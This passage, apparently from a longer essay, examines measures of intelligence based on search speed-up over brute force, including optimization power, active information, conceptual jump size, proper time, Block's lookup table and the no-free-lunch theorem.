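The effective branching factor, b, is the number of options per step that would produce N states if it were the same at every step. For example, a search that generates 1,093 states has b = 3, and one that generates 127 has b = 2. Lowering b from 3 to 2 therefore gives a speed-up of 8.6, or a search efficiency of 0.9 relative to the first search. The largest savings came from landmarks and from giving up on states with holes.

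We can see how much search each strategy saves because the puzzle and the baseline stay the same. But the program must find and store the landmarks before it can use them. Storing more landmarks makes solving faster but preparation longer. Someone who wants to solve the puzzle only once should count both the preparation time and the solving time.

The choice of description still matters for the Soma cube. Writing the puzzle as a logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for each pairing of a piece with a cell, gives 189 variables and about 8 × 10^56 settings, whereas seven steps with 29 options each give about 2 × 10^10 sequences of moves. A solver's score against blind guessing could therefore be more than 40 points higher with the formula than with the pieces. The full formula has over 150,000 clauses, and people cannot solve it by direct reasoning, although they can solve the wooden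 puzzle. Kardeş and colleagues conclude that the physical form of a puzzle can make the search more efficient. For example, two wooden pieces cannot occupy the same space, so a person never has to consider arrangements in which they overlap, and a score measured against the formula would credit the solver for search that the wooden pieces made unnecessary.

Reporting more than one baseline helps separate these contributions. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) uses neural networks to guide a search for chains of steps between equivalent versions of a physical theory. It compares this guided search with breadth-first search, which uses no knowledge of the subject, and with a second method that uses some physics. A saving over the first baseline but not the second could come from physics that was already known. The study also multiplies the speed-up by the success rate, so unsolved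 problems lower the score. The flatworm calculation does not correct for failures in this way, although some of the worms that Kapsetaki and colleagues put in barium died.

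## Measuring how improbable the result was

Calculating search efficiency requires knowing the resources used by both the organism and the random walk. A related measure depends only on the result and the chance that a random pick among all possible outcomes would have been at least as good.

### Yudkowsky's optimization power

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed this measure in *Optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and calls it optimization power. To calculate it:

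1. Rank all possible outcomes by the solver's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and divide by the total number of outcomes.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction.

A courier looking for a short route through ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. If the courier picks the fourth shortest, four orders are at least as good, or one in every 907,200, so the optimization power is 19.8 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome gives 19.9 bits.

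The calculation requires knowing what the solver wants. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a follow-up post, considers thirty coin tosses with a random-looking result. If some mind wanted exactly that result, it achieved a 1-in-2^30 outcome and scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes attributing a goal only if stating it shortens the description of what happens. Stating this goal takes about 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so the description gets no shorter. A goal is more useful for describing a strong chess program, because the program's victory is much easier to predict than its moves.

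### When it equals the log of the speed-up

Ortega and colleagues measure search difficulty as the logarithm of the expected number of blind tries needed to get a hit. If all outcomes are equally likely and a hit is any outcome at least as good as the one achieved, the chance of a hit is Yudkowsky's fraction. Optimization power is then the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of blind tries. For the courier, the expected number of tries is 907,200.

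The speed-up divides this number by the solver's own cost, so

log speed-up = optimization power − log2(solver's cost, in blind tries).

Log speed-up equals optimization power if the solver does as much work in total as one blind try. If the courier's planning program does as much work as checking 1,000 routes, its log speed-up is 9.8 bits, 10 fewer than its optimization power.

### Exhaustive search for ten minutes and for ten years

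There are 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders for 20 stops. Suppose a program checks a million of them a second, picked at random, and keeps the shortest. It checks 6 × 10^8 orders in ten minutes and 3.2 × 10^14 in ten years. After n checks, the best order found has an average optimization power of about log2 n + 0.8 bits. The program therefore scores 30 bits after ten minutes and 49 after ten years, although in both cases it is a brute-force search, with a speed-up of 1.

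The extra 0.8 bits come from luck. A speed-up compares two methods on a target fixed in advance, whereas optimization power uses whatever the search happened to find as its target. Even a single random order scores 1.4 bits on average, and a roulette player who wins on a single number scores more than 5.

In a comment on *Optimization*, Tim Tyler objected that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if one ignores time, resources and the number of evaluations. Given enough time, the courier's program would check every order and score 61 bits, the maximum.

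One reply is that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. A courier who has to leave in ten minutes can't use a route that takes ten years to find. This makes the score well defined, but then a faster computer raises it just as a better program does. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand.

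### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky doesn't equate optimization power with intelligence, which he defines as efficient cross-domain optimization. "Cross-domain" refers to breadth. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human who watches them can learn to do both. To measure efficiency, according to the summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one should divide optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. Evolution has great optimization power, but it has had 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's estimate, 10^44 experiments. He expects human engineers with the same resources would produce far better designs.

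Dividing by the resources used is a poor way to account for them. The courier's program earns 0.05 bits per second in a ten-minute search and 0.00000016 in a ten-year search, so the same program on the same machine looks 320,000 times less intelligent when it runs for longer. This happens because its bits grow only with the logarithm of the number of tries. A log speed-up instead subtracts the logarithm of the resources used, and is zero for both searches. In a 2012 discussion, *Seq Rerun: Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter added that bits per second are proportional to clock speed, and that a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent if it runs a billion times faster.

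Yudkowsky concedes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing bits by operations is naive. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Division gives them equal scores, but he thinks the second is probably much better designed. Log speed-up separates them. If a blind try takes one operation, blind search would achieve about 39.9 bits with a trillion operations and 40.9 with two trillion, so the log speed-up is about 0.1 bits for the first mind and 39.1 for the second.

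Subtraction still requires adding up different resources, such as memory and processor time. Hanson suggested borrowing the production function from economics, which gives a system's output as a function of its inputs and so shows how much an extra unit of each input adds. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by resources, only at the margin. Market prices could put the inputs on one scale, but somebody has to set those prices, and they can't be used to judge the intelligence of the economy that sets them. Yudkowsky accepts that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

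Shane Legg, who co-wrote the definition about achieving goals in many environments, objected in another comment on *Optimization* that a tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to find. The file of ten million identical bits is such a target.

Yudkowsky replied that difficulty and optimization power differ. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did their work once, but Deep Blue had to steer every game to a win. Similarly, writing identical bits seems easy because a person sees at once which program would do it. This defends the definition, but it also means that one line of code can have more optimization power than Kasparov. Dividing by resources favors the line of code even more, because running it takes very little computation. Only the requirement of breadth keeps it from counting as intelligent, and Yudkowsky gives no formula for breadth.

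Someone also has to decide which outcomes were possible. As with the flatworm's genes, this choice can determine most of the score. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, so the designers' score is enormous if every arrangement counts as possible. If the only possibilities are 4,000 ways of assembling the parts of the air conditioner, and one of them works, the score is about 12 bits. Outcomes that vary continuously can't be counted, so someone also has to choose how to weight them.

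### Active information

William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks compare chances of success instead of outcomes. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009), p is the probability that a blind search succeeds and q is the probability that an assisted search does. They define

active information = −log2(p/q) = log2(q/p).

A lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 settings, so a thief with eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000. If the thief knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 settings remain and the chance is 8 in 3,125. This is 32 times the original chance, which gives 5 bits of active information. The knowledge also cuts the expected number of tries by a factor of 32, so the log speed-up is 5 bits too.

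The two measures give different results when the searchers have more time. With 100,000 tries and no repeats, both thieves are certain to open the lock, so the active information is zero, but the informed thief is still 32 times faster. The baseline also matters. Dembski and Marks sometimes compare a search of many tries with a single blind try. Even a blind search then has more active information the longer it runs, about 10 bits for 1,024 tries, which is the same flaw as in the courier's ten-year search.

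The best-known example is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from random letters. With 28 positions and 27 possible characters, typing at random takes about 10^40 tries. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (Felsenstein, 2009) treats active information as the logarithm of the speed-up, and gives about 124 bits for a version of the program that takes 728 tries. The program is fast because it scores each attempt by how close it is to the phrase, much as the burglar hears when a dial on Simon's safe is right.

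Dembski and Marks want people who publish such programs to report how hard the problem is for blind search and how much active information the program contains. That is sensible advice, whatever one thinks of intelligent design. Tellgren (2007) had already pointed out, in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, that the new quantities in a draft of their work were logarithms of probabilities, renamed "information".

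### The argument for a designer

Advocates of intelligent design hold that living things show evidence of a designer. The 2009 paper doesn't mention this view directly, but Dembski announced the paper as a "Pro-ID" article. In this argument, evolution is a search that finds working organisms far more often than blind chance would, so it has active information, which must have come from somewhere. Marks traces the sources of that information to an intelligent designer, in a passage that Felsenstein quotes in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015).

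Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert support the argument with a theorem about choosing a search at random. They represent each search by the probabilities of its possible results. Averaged over all such searches, the chance of success is p, the same as for blind search. At most a fraction p/q of the searches can then succeed with probability q or more, because a larger fraction would push the average above p. If p is one in a million and q is one half, at most one search in 500,000 succeeds at least half the time. Drawing one of these at random has an improbability of at least 18.9 bits, which equals the active information provided by a search that succeeds with probability one half.

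Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, accept the mathematics but dispute its relevance to evolution. Most of the searches in the theorem ignore fitness, and some prefer less fit organisms. Organisms that reproduce and differ in fitness already carry out a very unusual kind of search, though no one selected it.

They illustrate this with an imaginary organism that has 1,000 letters of DNA. It starts from a random sequence, looks at all 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one letter, and moves to the fittest of these if that is fitter than its current sequence. After one step, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a blind draw to have reached the fittest sequence of all, because it succeeds if it started at that sequence or any of its 3,000 neighbours. This is 11.6 bits of active information, regardless of how fitness varies across the other sequences.

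English also simulated the worst case, in which every sequence has a random fitness unrelated to its neighbours'. The organism climbed until no neighbour was fitter, and typically ended up fitter than 99.98% of all sequences, which is about 12 bits of optimization power. Felsenstein and English say real fitness is much smoother, because distant objects interact only weakly and a small change in DNA usually has limited effects. On the smoothest possible fitness surface, the organism could start from any of about 10^107 sequences and reach the best one within 49 steps.

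Ewert replied that one still has to explain why the fitness surface is suitable, since a process that tends to produce birds is at least as improbable as birds. Felsenstein answered that reproduction and ordinary physics may be enough to explain it, and that the theorem gives no reason to think otherwise. He and English consider whether somebody designed the laws of physics a question for cosmologists. Felsenstein had also pointed out in 2009 that a designer who arranged smooth fitness surfaces would be relying on natural selection.

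Another disputed step is giving every outcome the same probability. Dembski and Marks justify this by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which recommends equal probabilities when nothing is known. In a reply to them, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2007) argued that a uniform distribution is a model assumption and therefore needs evidence before anyone can use it to draw conclusions about nature. Dembski has continued to develop his argument, and *Nature's Missing Law of Information* announces his 2025 monograph on it.

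None of this criticism affects the formula, which is just the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. But the formula doesn't show where an advantage came from. A program with Dawkins's phrase in its code gets it right on the first try and has the maximum of 133 bits of active information, and so does a program that works out the phrase from clues before its first try.

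## How past experience shortens a search, and how to count its cost

Suppose a thief has opened several of an owner's bicycle locks and found three identical digits each time. The thief will start the next lock with 000, 111 and 222. If the owner has used identical digits again, the lock opens after 5.5 tries on average instead of 500.5, a speed-up of 91, or 6.5 bits. This speed-up came from experience, which also took work to acquire. A fair comparison of solvers has to establish how much past problems can shorten a new search, and whether the time spent on them counts as part of the solver's work.

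### Conceptual jump size

In the 1980s Solomonoff designed a machine that would learn from the problems it solved. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), first published in 1986, explains the machine's search method with the example of a gambling house. All bets have the same prize but different prices and chances of winning, and the gambler can place each bet only once. The cheapest way to win, on average, is to place the bets in order of chance per dollar, highest first. A $1 bet with a 10% chance should come before a $5 bet with a 30% chance, because that order costs $5.50 on average and the reverse order costs $5.70.

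Levin search finds a solution within a small multiple of t/p, where t is the time it takes to run and check the program that solves the problem, and p is that program's prior probability of success. Ray Solomonoff named this ratio the conceptual jump size. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff quotes his recollection that he had used it as a rough estimate of search time before he met Levin, but had no proof that a search could achieve it.

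A teacher can use the jump size to plan a machine's lessons. According to Solomonoff's *MAIN Points of Algorithmic Probability* (1985), the teacher can predict from it, without running a program, how long a machine with given knowledge will need to solve a problem. The prediction is an upper limit, because the machine may find a better solution than the one the teacher had in mind.

The probabilities change as the machine learns. After each solved problem, it searches for a shorter description of all its solutions. Parts that occur often get short codes, and therefore high probabilities. In one of Solomonoff's examples, the machine is given lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and must find a program that computes the last number. It has seven symbols, three for the inputs and four for arithmetic operations. The program "first input, second input, add" has three symbols, so its probability is 1/343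 at the start. After many examples, the machine has learned that programs nearly always begin with the first two inputs, which raises the probability to about 1/7. When it has also learned that a plus sign goes with "add", the probability is close to 1. The search is then over 300 times shorter than at the start, a gain of more than 8 bits.

The speed-up is much larger for longer programs. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, considers a program that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10^-16. Its jump size is 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. If compression halves the length of the program's code, its probability rises to 10^-8 and the search takes 100 seconds. This is a speed-up of 10^8, or 27 bits. Compression by a factor of three would cut the search to 0.2 seconds. Solomonoff guessed that factors of two to three were realistic.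 A text compressor had shrunk a file of Lisp code by a factor of 6.3, but much of that came from abbreviating long function names, which doesn't help find programs.

In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural (2011) reports a small test of this idea. His system took 7,150 seconds to solve six simple problems without learning, and 245 seconds when it learned from each solution, a 29-fold speed-up. It solved one of the problems, computing the fourth power of a number, 272 times faster by reusing code for squaring.

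Özkural also points out that learning is useless if updating the probabilities takes too long. Solomonoff proposed spending about as much time on the update as on solving the problem. This doubles the total time, which reduces the log speed-up by one bit. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* also extracts reusable knowledge from a series of problems.

### Proper time

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto extend this analysis to systems that choose their steps at random, as language models do. The running time of such a system is hard to define, because a lucky run can be very short.

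Suppose we need to find a 20-bit password. One program tries all 2^20 passwords, about a million. Another guesses the first ten bits and then tries all 1,024 ways to complete them. Each of its runs is 1,024 times shorter, but only one run in 1,024 finds the password, so guessing saves no computation overall.

Achille and Soatto call the series of steps from a problem to its answer a trajectory, h. If T(h) is the number of steps and ν(h) is the probability that the system takes them, the proper time is the smallest value of

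T(h) / ν(h)

over all trajectories that end in a correct answer. It is about a million for both password programs. The formula is Solomonoff's conceptual jump size with a trajectory in place of a program.

Achille and Soatto show that a search can find the answer in at most twice the proper time if it can look up the system's probabilities. The search keeps many unfinished trajectories and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. Running the system until it finishes can take far longer. For example, a system that solves a problem in 100 steps with a probability of 99%, and otherwise enters an endless loop, has an infinite expected running time but a proper time of about 101 steps.

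### Why information shortens a search

A trajectory with probability ν(h) has an ideal code length of ℓ(h) = −log2 ν(h) bits, so its proper time is T(h) · 2^ℓ(h). Training on past data D changes the probability, and with it the code length, which becomes ℓ(h|D). If the number of steps stays the same, it cancels out, and

speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

The base-2 log of the speed-up equals the number of bits by which the data shorten the trajectory's description. Achille and Soatto define this number as the algorithmic mutual information between the trajectory and the data, measured using the model. Özkural had already calculated that reusing an earlier solution can shorten a search by at most a factor of 2 to the power of the mutual information, not counting the time for the update.

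The theorem follows from the definitions in one line of algebra. The harder part of the argument is proving that a search can achieve the proper time. The formula describes a single trajectory, but training can change which trajectory is best. When it does, the log speed-up lies between the bits gained by the old best trajectory and those gained by the new one.

This version of mutual information depends on what the model can do with the data. For example, a model that cannot factor numbers gains zero bits and no speed from the scrap of paper that has the product of two primes written on it, although in Kolmogorov's sense the paper contains nearly all the information about the lock's setting.

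The baseline has also changed from brute-force search to the same system before training. The two are equivalent only if the untrained system gives every candidate an equal chance. A system with a lot of built-in knowledge may gain little from training and still be far faster than brute force.

A prompt affects the search in the same way as training data. A hint with ten useful bits of information cuts the search by a factor of 1,024, for example from 17 hours to one minute. A prompt with a complete plan removes the search and leaves only the T(h) steps of carrying it out. A misleading hint that makes the right trajectory a quarter as likely makes the search four times as long.

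### How much a source of problems can teach

Suppose a factory gives all its twenty-dial locks the same first twelve digits and picks the other eight at random for each lock. A thief who has seen the combinations of a few of these locks knows the twelve digits, which gives a log speed-up of 40 bits on the next lock. Seeing another thousand combinations adds nothing, because each lock's remaining digits are independent of the others'.

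Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this limit. If past solutions and the new one are drawn independently from the same source q, the past solutions help only because they provide information about q. That information is at most K(q), the length in bits of the shortest description of q, so the log speed-up from learning cannot exceed K(q) bits. For the factory, K(q) is about 40 bits plus a few lines of code.

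In a world that follows the universal prior, past solutions help very little in finding the next one, even though the prior favours strings with short programs. This is because a few lines are enough to define the prior, so K(q) is small. The chance that n past solutions share more than k bits with the next one is at most c·n·2^-k, where c is a constant. With c = 1, the chance that 1,000 past solutions share more than 30 bits with the next one is at most about one in a million.

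A factory that followed the universal prior would write a new program for each lock by tossing coins. Many of the locks would have a pattern, but the pattern of one would not help predict the next. A searcher who starts from the universal prior already expects patterns and has nothing more to learn from these locks. Learning helps most when the source has a lot of fixed detail, such as the twelve digits. A random source need not be complex in this sense. A factory that picks all twenty digits at random also has a short description, and its old locks don't help either.

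Human writing seems to contain a great deal of fixed detail. By an empirical rule called Hilberg's law, the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text, each of length n, grows in proportion to n^β. Achille and Soatto put β at about 0.8 for natural language. They illustrate the law with an endless stock of unchanging facts, a few of which come up all the time and most only rarely.

If solutions follow this law, training on n tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a log speed-up for a solution of T tokens of roughly

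T^β − β·T / n^(1−β).

The first term is the upper limit, and the second is the shortfall from limited data. Achille and Soatto conclude that n should grow in proportion to T^(1/(1−β)). With β = 0.8 the exponent is 5, but they give 1.25, which is 1/β. They therefore estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 training tokens, while their formula gives 10^20.

The amount of data needed depends on how close to the ceiling the model must get. If the unknown constant of proportionality is 1, the ceiling for 10,000 tokens is 1,585 bits. Getting within one bit of that takes about 3 × 10^19 training tokens, but 330 million are enough to reach 90% of the ceiling, and 100,000 to reach half. Achille and Soatto say their estimate is clearly too low for a model trained from scratch, but for other reasons. For example, a fact may have to appear several times in training before the model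 can identify it as useful.

### Savants

Training a model only for correct answers does not require it to learn anything about the problems. Given enough time, a search over all possible moves will find the best move in a chess position without any training. Achille and Soatto warn that very large models with very large computing budgets could likewise answer correctly without having learned anything about the problems, and they call such models savants.

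If an untrained system needs L steps to solve a problem and has a limit of T steps, it has to learn at least log2(L/T) bits to finish in time. With L = 2^40 and a limit of 2^20 steps, it needs to learn at least 20 bits. If the limit rises to 2^40 steps, it doesn't need to learn any. A higher limit can therefore lead to a model that gets everything right but has learned less. This argument is theoretical, and a model with a high limit could still learn more than it needs to. Achille and Soatto recommend subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the proper time.

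Solomonoff had a similar worry about giving hard problems to machines with little training. He thought success would be "more a tribute to progress in hardware design" than to any understanding of learning.

A savant works out every answer by brute-force search and remembers nothing, so its speed-up over brute force is 1. Measuring speed-up can therefore identify a savant, which counting correct answers cannot do. However, a high speed-up does not prove insight, because a machine that has memorised every answer has the highest possible speed-up without working anything out.

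### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block considers an improved version, in which a machine counts as intelligent if it can give a sensible reply to anything a person types.

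Block's counterexample is a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each remark by the judge, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Block's verdict that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Block holds that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present this thought experiment, known as "Blockhead", as a knockdown objection to the test.

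A definition of intelligence should give the right result even for a machine that nobody could build, like this one. With 50 characters to choose from, there are more than 10^849 possible remarks of 500 characters, and the list needs a reply to each of them at every point in the conversation.

The table looks even better if the test also measures speed. McDermott notes that the table would have to store a delay with each reply, because otherwise the judge would notice that it divides 40,803 by 203 as quickly as it adds 347 and 702.

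McDermott, a computer scientist, rejects the comparison with a toaster. He argues that if a program could model a human mind, other programs could automatically turn it into a table of replies, without anyone having to write the conversations. The table would then be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who calls the program intelligent should say the same of the table. This is a good reply to the claim that a table must be trivial. But the transformation moves the program's work to an earlier time and multiplies it, because the table needs a reply for every possible conversation, including the vast majority that will never happen.

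### Two tables of the same size

The same issue arises with tables that people can build. Suppose a function scrambles each 40-bit string into a different 40-bit string, and the problem is to find the string that produces a given output. Picking strings at random takes 2^40 tries on average, or 18 minutes at a billion tries a second.

Instead, one could run the function once on all 2^40 strings and store each string under its output. At five bytes per string, this inversion table takes up 5.5 terabytes. With it, one can answer any question about the function in one step. If a lookup takes as much computation as one try, the log speed-up is 40 bits.

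Now suppose there are 2^40 unrelated problems of this kind, each with its own function and a single output to trace back. A catalogue of the answers takes up 5.5 terabytes and has a log speed-up of 40 bits, the same as the inversion table. But filling the catalogue takes about 2^80 tries, or 38 million years at a billion tries a second, compared with 18 minutes for the inversion table. Every try for the inversion table fills an entry, because the string tried is an answer for whatever output it produces. A try for the catalogue can only help with one problem, and it nearly always fails.

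Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish the two tables, because a few lines of brute-force code can regenerate either one from a list of the problems. Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length, does distinguish them if brute force is the best method available. Leaving aside program length, Kt is about 40 bits for the inversion table and 80 for the catalogue.

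### Counting only the cost of answering

If we count only the computation used to answer, the two tables tie at 40 bits, and no other solver can beat them on their own questions. This rule is right for someone who already owns the system and wants an answer now, but as a measure of intelligence it ranks Block's machine above every human.

Under this rule, animals get full credit for abilities they inherit. If flatworms have a built-in response to barium, as the 2026 experiment suggested they might, they keep their score even though they do no searching. Solomonoff compares a learning machine's starting knowledge with what a human infant is born with, such as an immune system prepared for certain kinds of challenges and the ability to learn whatever language it hears.

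The measure likewise doesn't count the computation used to train a model. A model that remembers a proof from its training data then scores higher than one that works it out, because remembering takes fewer steps.

### Spreading the cost of preparation over its uses

The alternative is to add a share of the preparation to each answer. If blind search costs B, an answer costs a, and preparation costs C and serves m questions, then

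speed-up = B / (a + C/m).

With m = 1, all the up-front work counts against a single question. This table shows the log speed-up in bits for different questions, each asked once.

| What counts | Inversion table | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 40 | 40 |
| All preparation, for one question | 0 | −40 |
| Preparation spread over 1,000 questions | 10 | −30 |
| Preparation spread over all 2^40 questions | 39 | 0 |

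The inversion table matches brute force on the first question and saves work on each later one. The catalogue can beat brute force only if people repeat questions. This fits the intuition that the inversion table uses something the problems have in common, while the catalogue just stores the results of brute force.

The rule works less well for trained models. Suppose that training a model takes 10^25 operations, answering each question takes 10^15, and blind search would take 10^30 per question. If we count only the operations used to answer, the speed-up is 15 orders of magnitude. If we include training, it is 5 after the first question, 8 after a thousand and almost 15 after a trillion. The score therefore depends partly on how much the model is used, even though the model itself doesn't change.

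One also has to decide where the preparation begins. Copying the finished catalogue takes about an hour and a half at a gigabyte a second, and the copy's owner could claim that this was all the preparation. Similarly, a model may learn in seconds from a proof that took mathematicians years to find. Even Özkural's small system had a head start, because he gave it a high-level programming language, which he says already contains much intelligence.

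For animals, the preparation includes evolution. If all 10^44 experiments in Yudkowsky's estimate counted toward one animal's search, its speed-up would be far below 1 on almost any problem. But if each experiment was the life of one organism, and the experiments are divided equally among all organisms, each organism's share is a single life. Biology doesn't determine which share is correct.

### Charging for memory

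We can count a program's memory against it without knowing its history. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the 1990s that a program taking the Turing test should also be limited to a reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. McDermott notes that Block's table would fail this requirement.

Levin search penalizes size by halving a program's share of time for every additional bit of length. The inversion table and the catalogue each contain 44 trillion bits, so subtracting the length of either from a log speed-up of 40 bits gives a score of about minus 44 trillion. But trained models and brains score almost as badly. A 100-gigabyte model contains 800 billion bits, which far exceeds the log speed-up it could achieve on any single problem with an answer of ordinary length.

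A fairer method divides a system's memory by the number of questions it can answer. Each of the two tables then uses 40 bits per question, which exactly cancels its log speed-up of 40 bits. The same is true of any table that stores its answers in full, if the best possible log speed-up equals the length of the answer. A 100-gigabyte model that saves 40 bits per question offsets its size after 20 billion different questions, and each further question adds a net gain. A table never reaches a net gain, because it runs out of entries first.

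This rule treats the inversion table and the catalogue alike, even though the table took 18 minutes to fill and the catalogue took 38 million years. If we count the length of the shortest program that could regenerate the table, instead of the memory in use, the inversion table adds almost nothing to the count. But regenerating it takes 18 minutes, so the short program doesn't provide the quick answers that gave the table its 40 bits. For an animal, one has to choose whether to count the genome, which has about 6 billion bits in humans, or everything the brain has stored since birth.

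According to Grace Solomonoff's notes, in 1981 Ray Solomonoff considered another way to charge for equipment, which multiplies its price by the time a computation occupies it. A lookup occupies 5.5 terabytes for a tiny fraction of a second, so it costs very little if the table is constantly used for other questions, but a lot if the table goes unused for most of the year.

No rule based on cost alone can show whether a system can handle a problem it was not prepared for. The AI researcher François Chollet proposes correcting directly for prior knowledge and experience. With the two tables, a tester can ask about a function that neither one lists. Both then fall back on brute force, so their speed-up drops to 1. It is harder to be sure that a question is new to a trained model, because the training data may contain the answer in other words or the solution to a very similar problem.

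## Whether speed-ups on many problems add up to general intelligence

A question that is new to a system tests one ability, whereas general intelligence covers many. The case for measuring general intelligence by speed-up over brute-force search has four premises:

1. An intelligent system finds solutions at a lower cost than blind search.
2. One can measure this saving on each problem.
3. The savings on different problems combine into a single number.
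4. Only a generally intelligent system gets a high number.

*Efficiency Theory* (2011) comes close to asserting the first three. It proposes a universal measure for any subject, which divides the computational steps, memory cells or other resources an algorithm uses by the number brute force requires. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, also argues for counting resources. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want but one needs far fewer resources, that one seems more intelligent. For its working definition of intelligence, the institute therefore adopts Yudkowsky's formula, optimization power divided by resources used.

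Few people would dispute the first premise. The second fails for problems without a verifier, and the flatworm's score shows how much a score can depend on the baseline. The last two premises are doubtful even for problems whose verifiers and baselines everyone accepts.

### A sorting routine that matches the flatworm

Suppose the problem is to put 23 numbered cards in order. The blind method is to shuffle them, check the result and repeat until they are in order. There are 2.6 × 10^22 possible orders, so this takes that many shuffles on average. Each shuffle takes 22 swaps. Each check takes fewer than two comparisons on average, because it can stop at the first pair in the wrong order. The swaps and comparisons total about 6 × 10^23 steps.

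Insertion sort, which beginning programmers learn, takes the cards one at a time and moves each left past any larger ones. For 23 cards this takes about 146 comparisons and 127 swaps on average, or roughly 270 steps. The speed-up is 2 × 10^21, and its base-10 logarithm is 21.4, compared with 21.3 for Chis-Ciure and Levin's flatworm. The routine is a few lines long and can only sort.

The fourth premise need not hold for programs, though it seems natural because something like it is true of people. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) starts from Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. Someone who is very quick at unfamiliar puzzles is therefore probably good at much else, but this inference relies on a correlation within a population of people.

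Insertion sort would get a low combined score because it would score zero on nearly everything except sorting. But a program could score well by containing a hundred routines, one for each problem in the test. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make this point about IQ tests, which rely on the test-taker not being a collection of algorithms for answering common IQ questions. A computer could be such a collection and get a respectable score while being nearly useless outside the test. Legg and Hutter also argue that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

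### How one skill can dominate an average

The third premise also has a flaw, because the log speed-up grows with the size of the problem. This table shows insertion sort's score for different numbers of cards.

| Cards | Average steps for insertion sort | Log speed-up (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 5.9 |
| 23 | 270 | 21.4 |
| 52 | 1,370 | 66.5 |
| 100 | 5,040 | 156.3 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 2,564.9 |

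On a test of 100 problems, one of which is to sort 1,000 cards, a program that sorts by insertion and uses brute force for everything else saves an average of 25.6 orders of magnitude over brute force. A system that saves 20 orders of magnitude on every problem scores lower. If there were only 23 cards, the first program would average 0.2 with the same sorting routine. The examiner can therefore decide which system scores higher by choosing the number of cards.

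Averaging the speed-ups themselves makes this worse. A single speed-up of 10^21 would outweigh a billion speed-ups of 10^11.

Taking the median instead of the average would stop one large score from dominating. The narrow program would then score zero, and the other system would score 20. But the median depends on what counts as a separate problem. If the test had 60 problems about sorting numbers, names, dates and so on, the narrow program would have the higher median.

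Another approach is to measure the saving per level of the search, for example with the effective branching factor, which Kardeş and colleagues used for the Soma cube. Lowering it from 3 to 2 gives a speed-up of less than 10 in a search six levels deep, but about 3 × 10^10 in one 60 levels deep, although the improvement per level is the same. A solver therefore doesn't score higher on this measure just because the problem is larger. However, the measure requires a search with a definite number of levels, and many methods, including insertion sort, don't search through a tree of choices.

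### Equal weight for every possible problem

No search method is better than any other if we avoid choosing problems by giving equal weight to all possible ones. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s.

Suppose a thief believes that the first digit of a three-digit bicycle lock is 7 and tries 700 to 799 first. The lock opens after 50.5 tries on average if the thief is right, and after 550.5 if not, because the first 100 tries are wasted. One setting in ten begins with 7, so the average over all 1,000 settings is 500.5, the same as for counting up from 000.

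The theorem also covers problems with partial feedback, such as the clicks of Simon's safe. If every possible way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, the scores seen so far give no information about untried candidates, so no rule for choosing the next one can help. Across all possible safes, clicks mislead as often as they help. The theorem applies to methods that never repeat a candidate, and measures their performance only by the number of tries.

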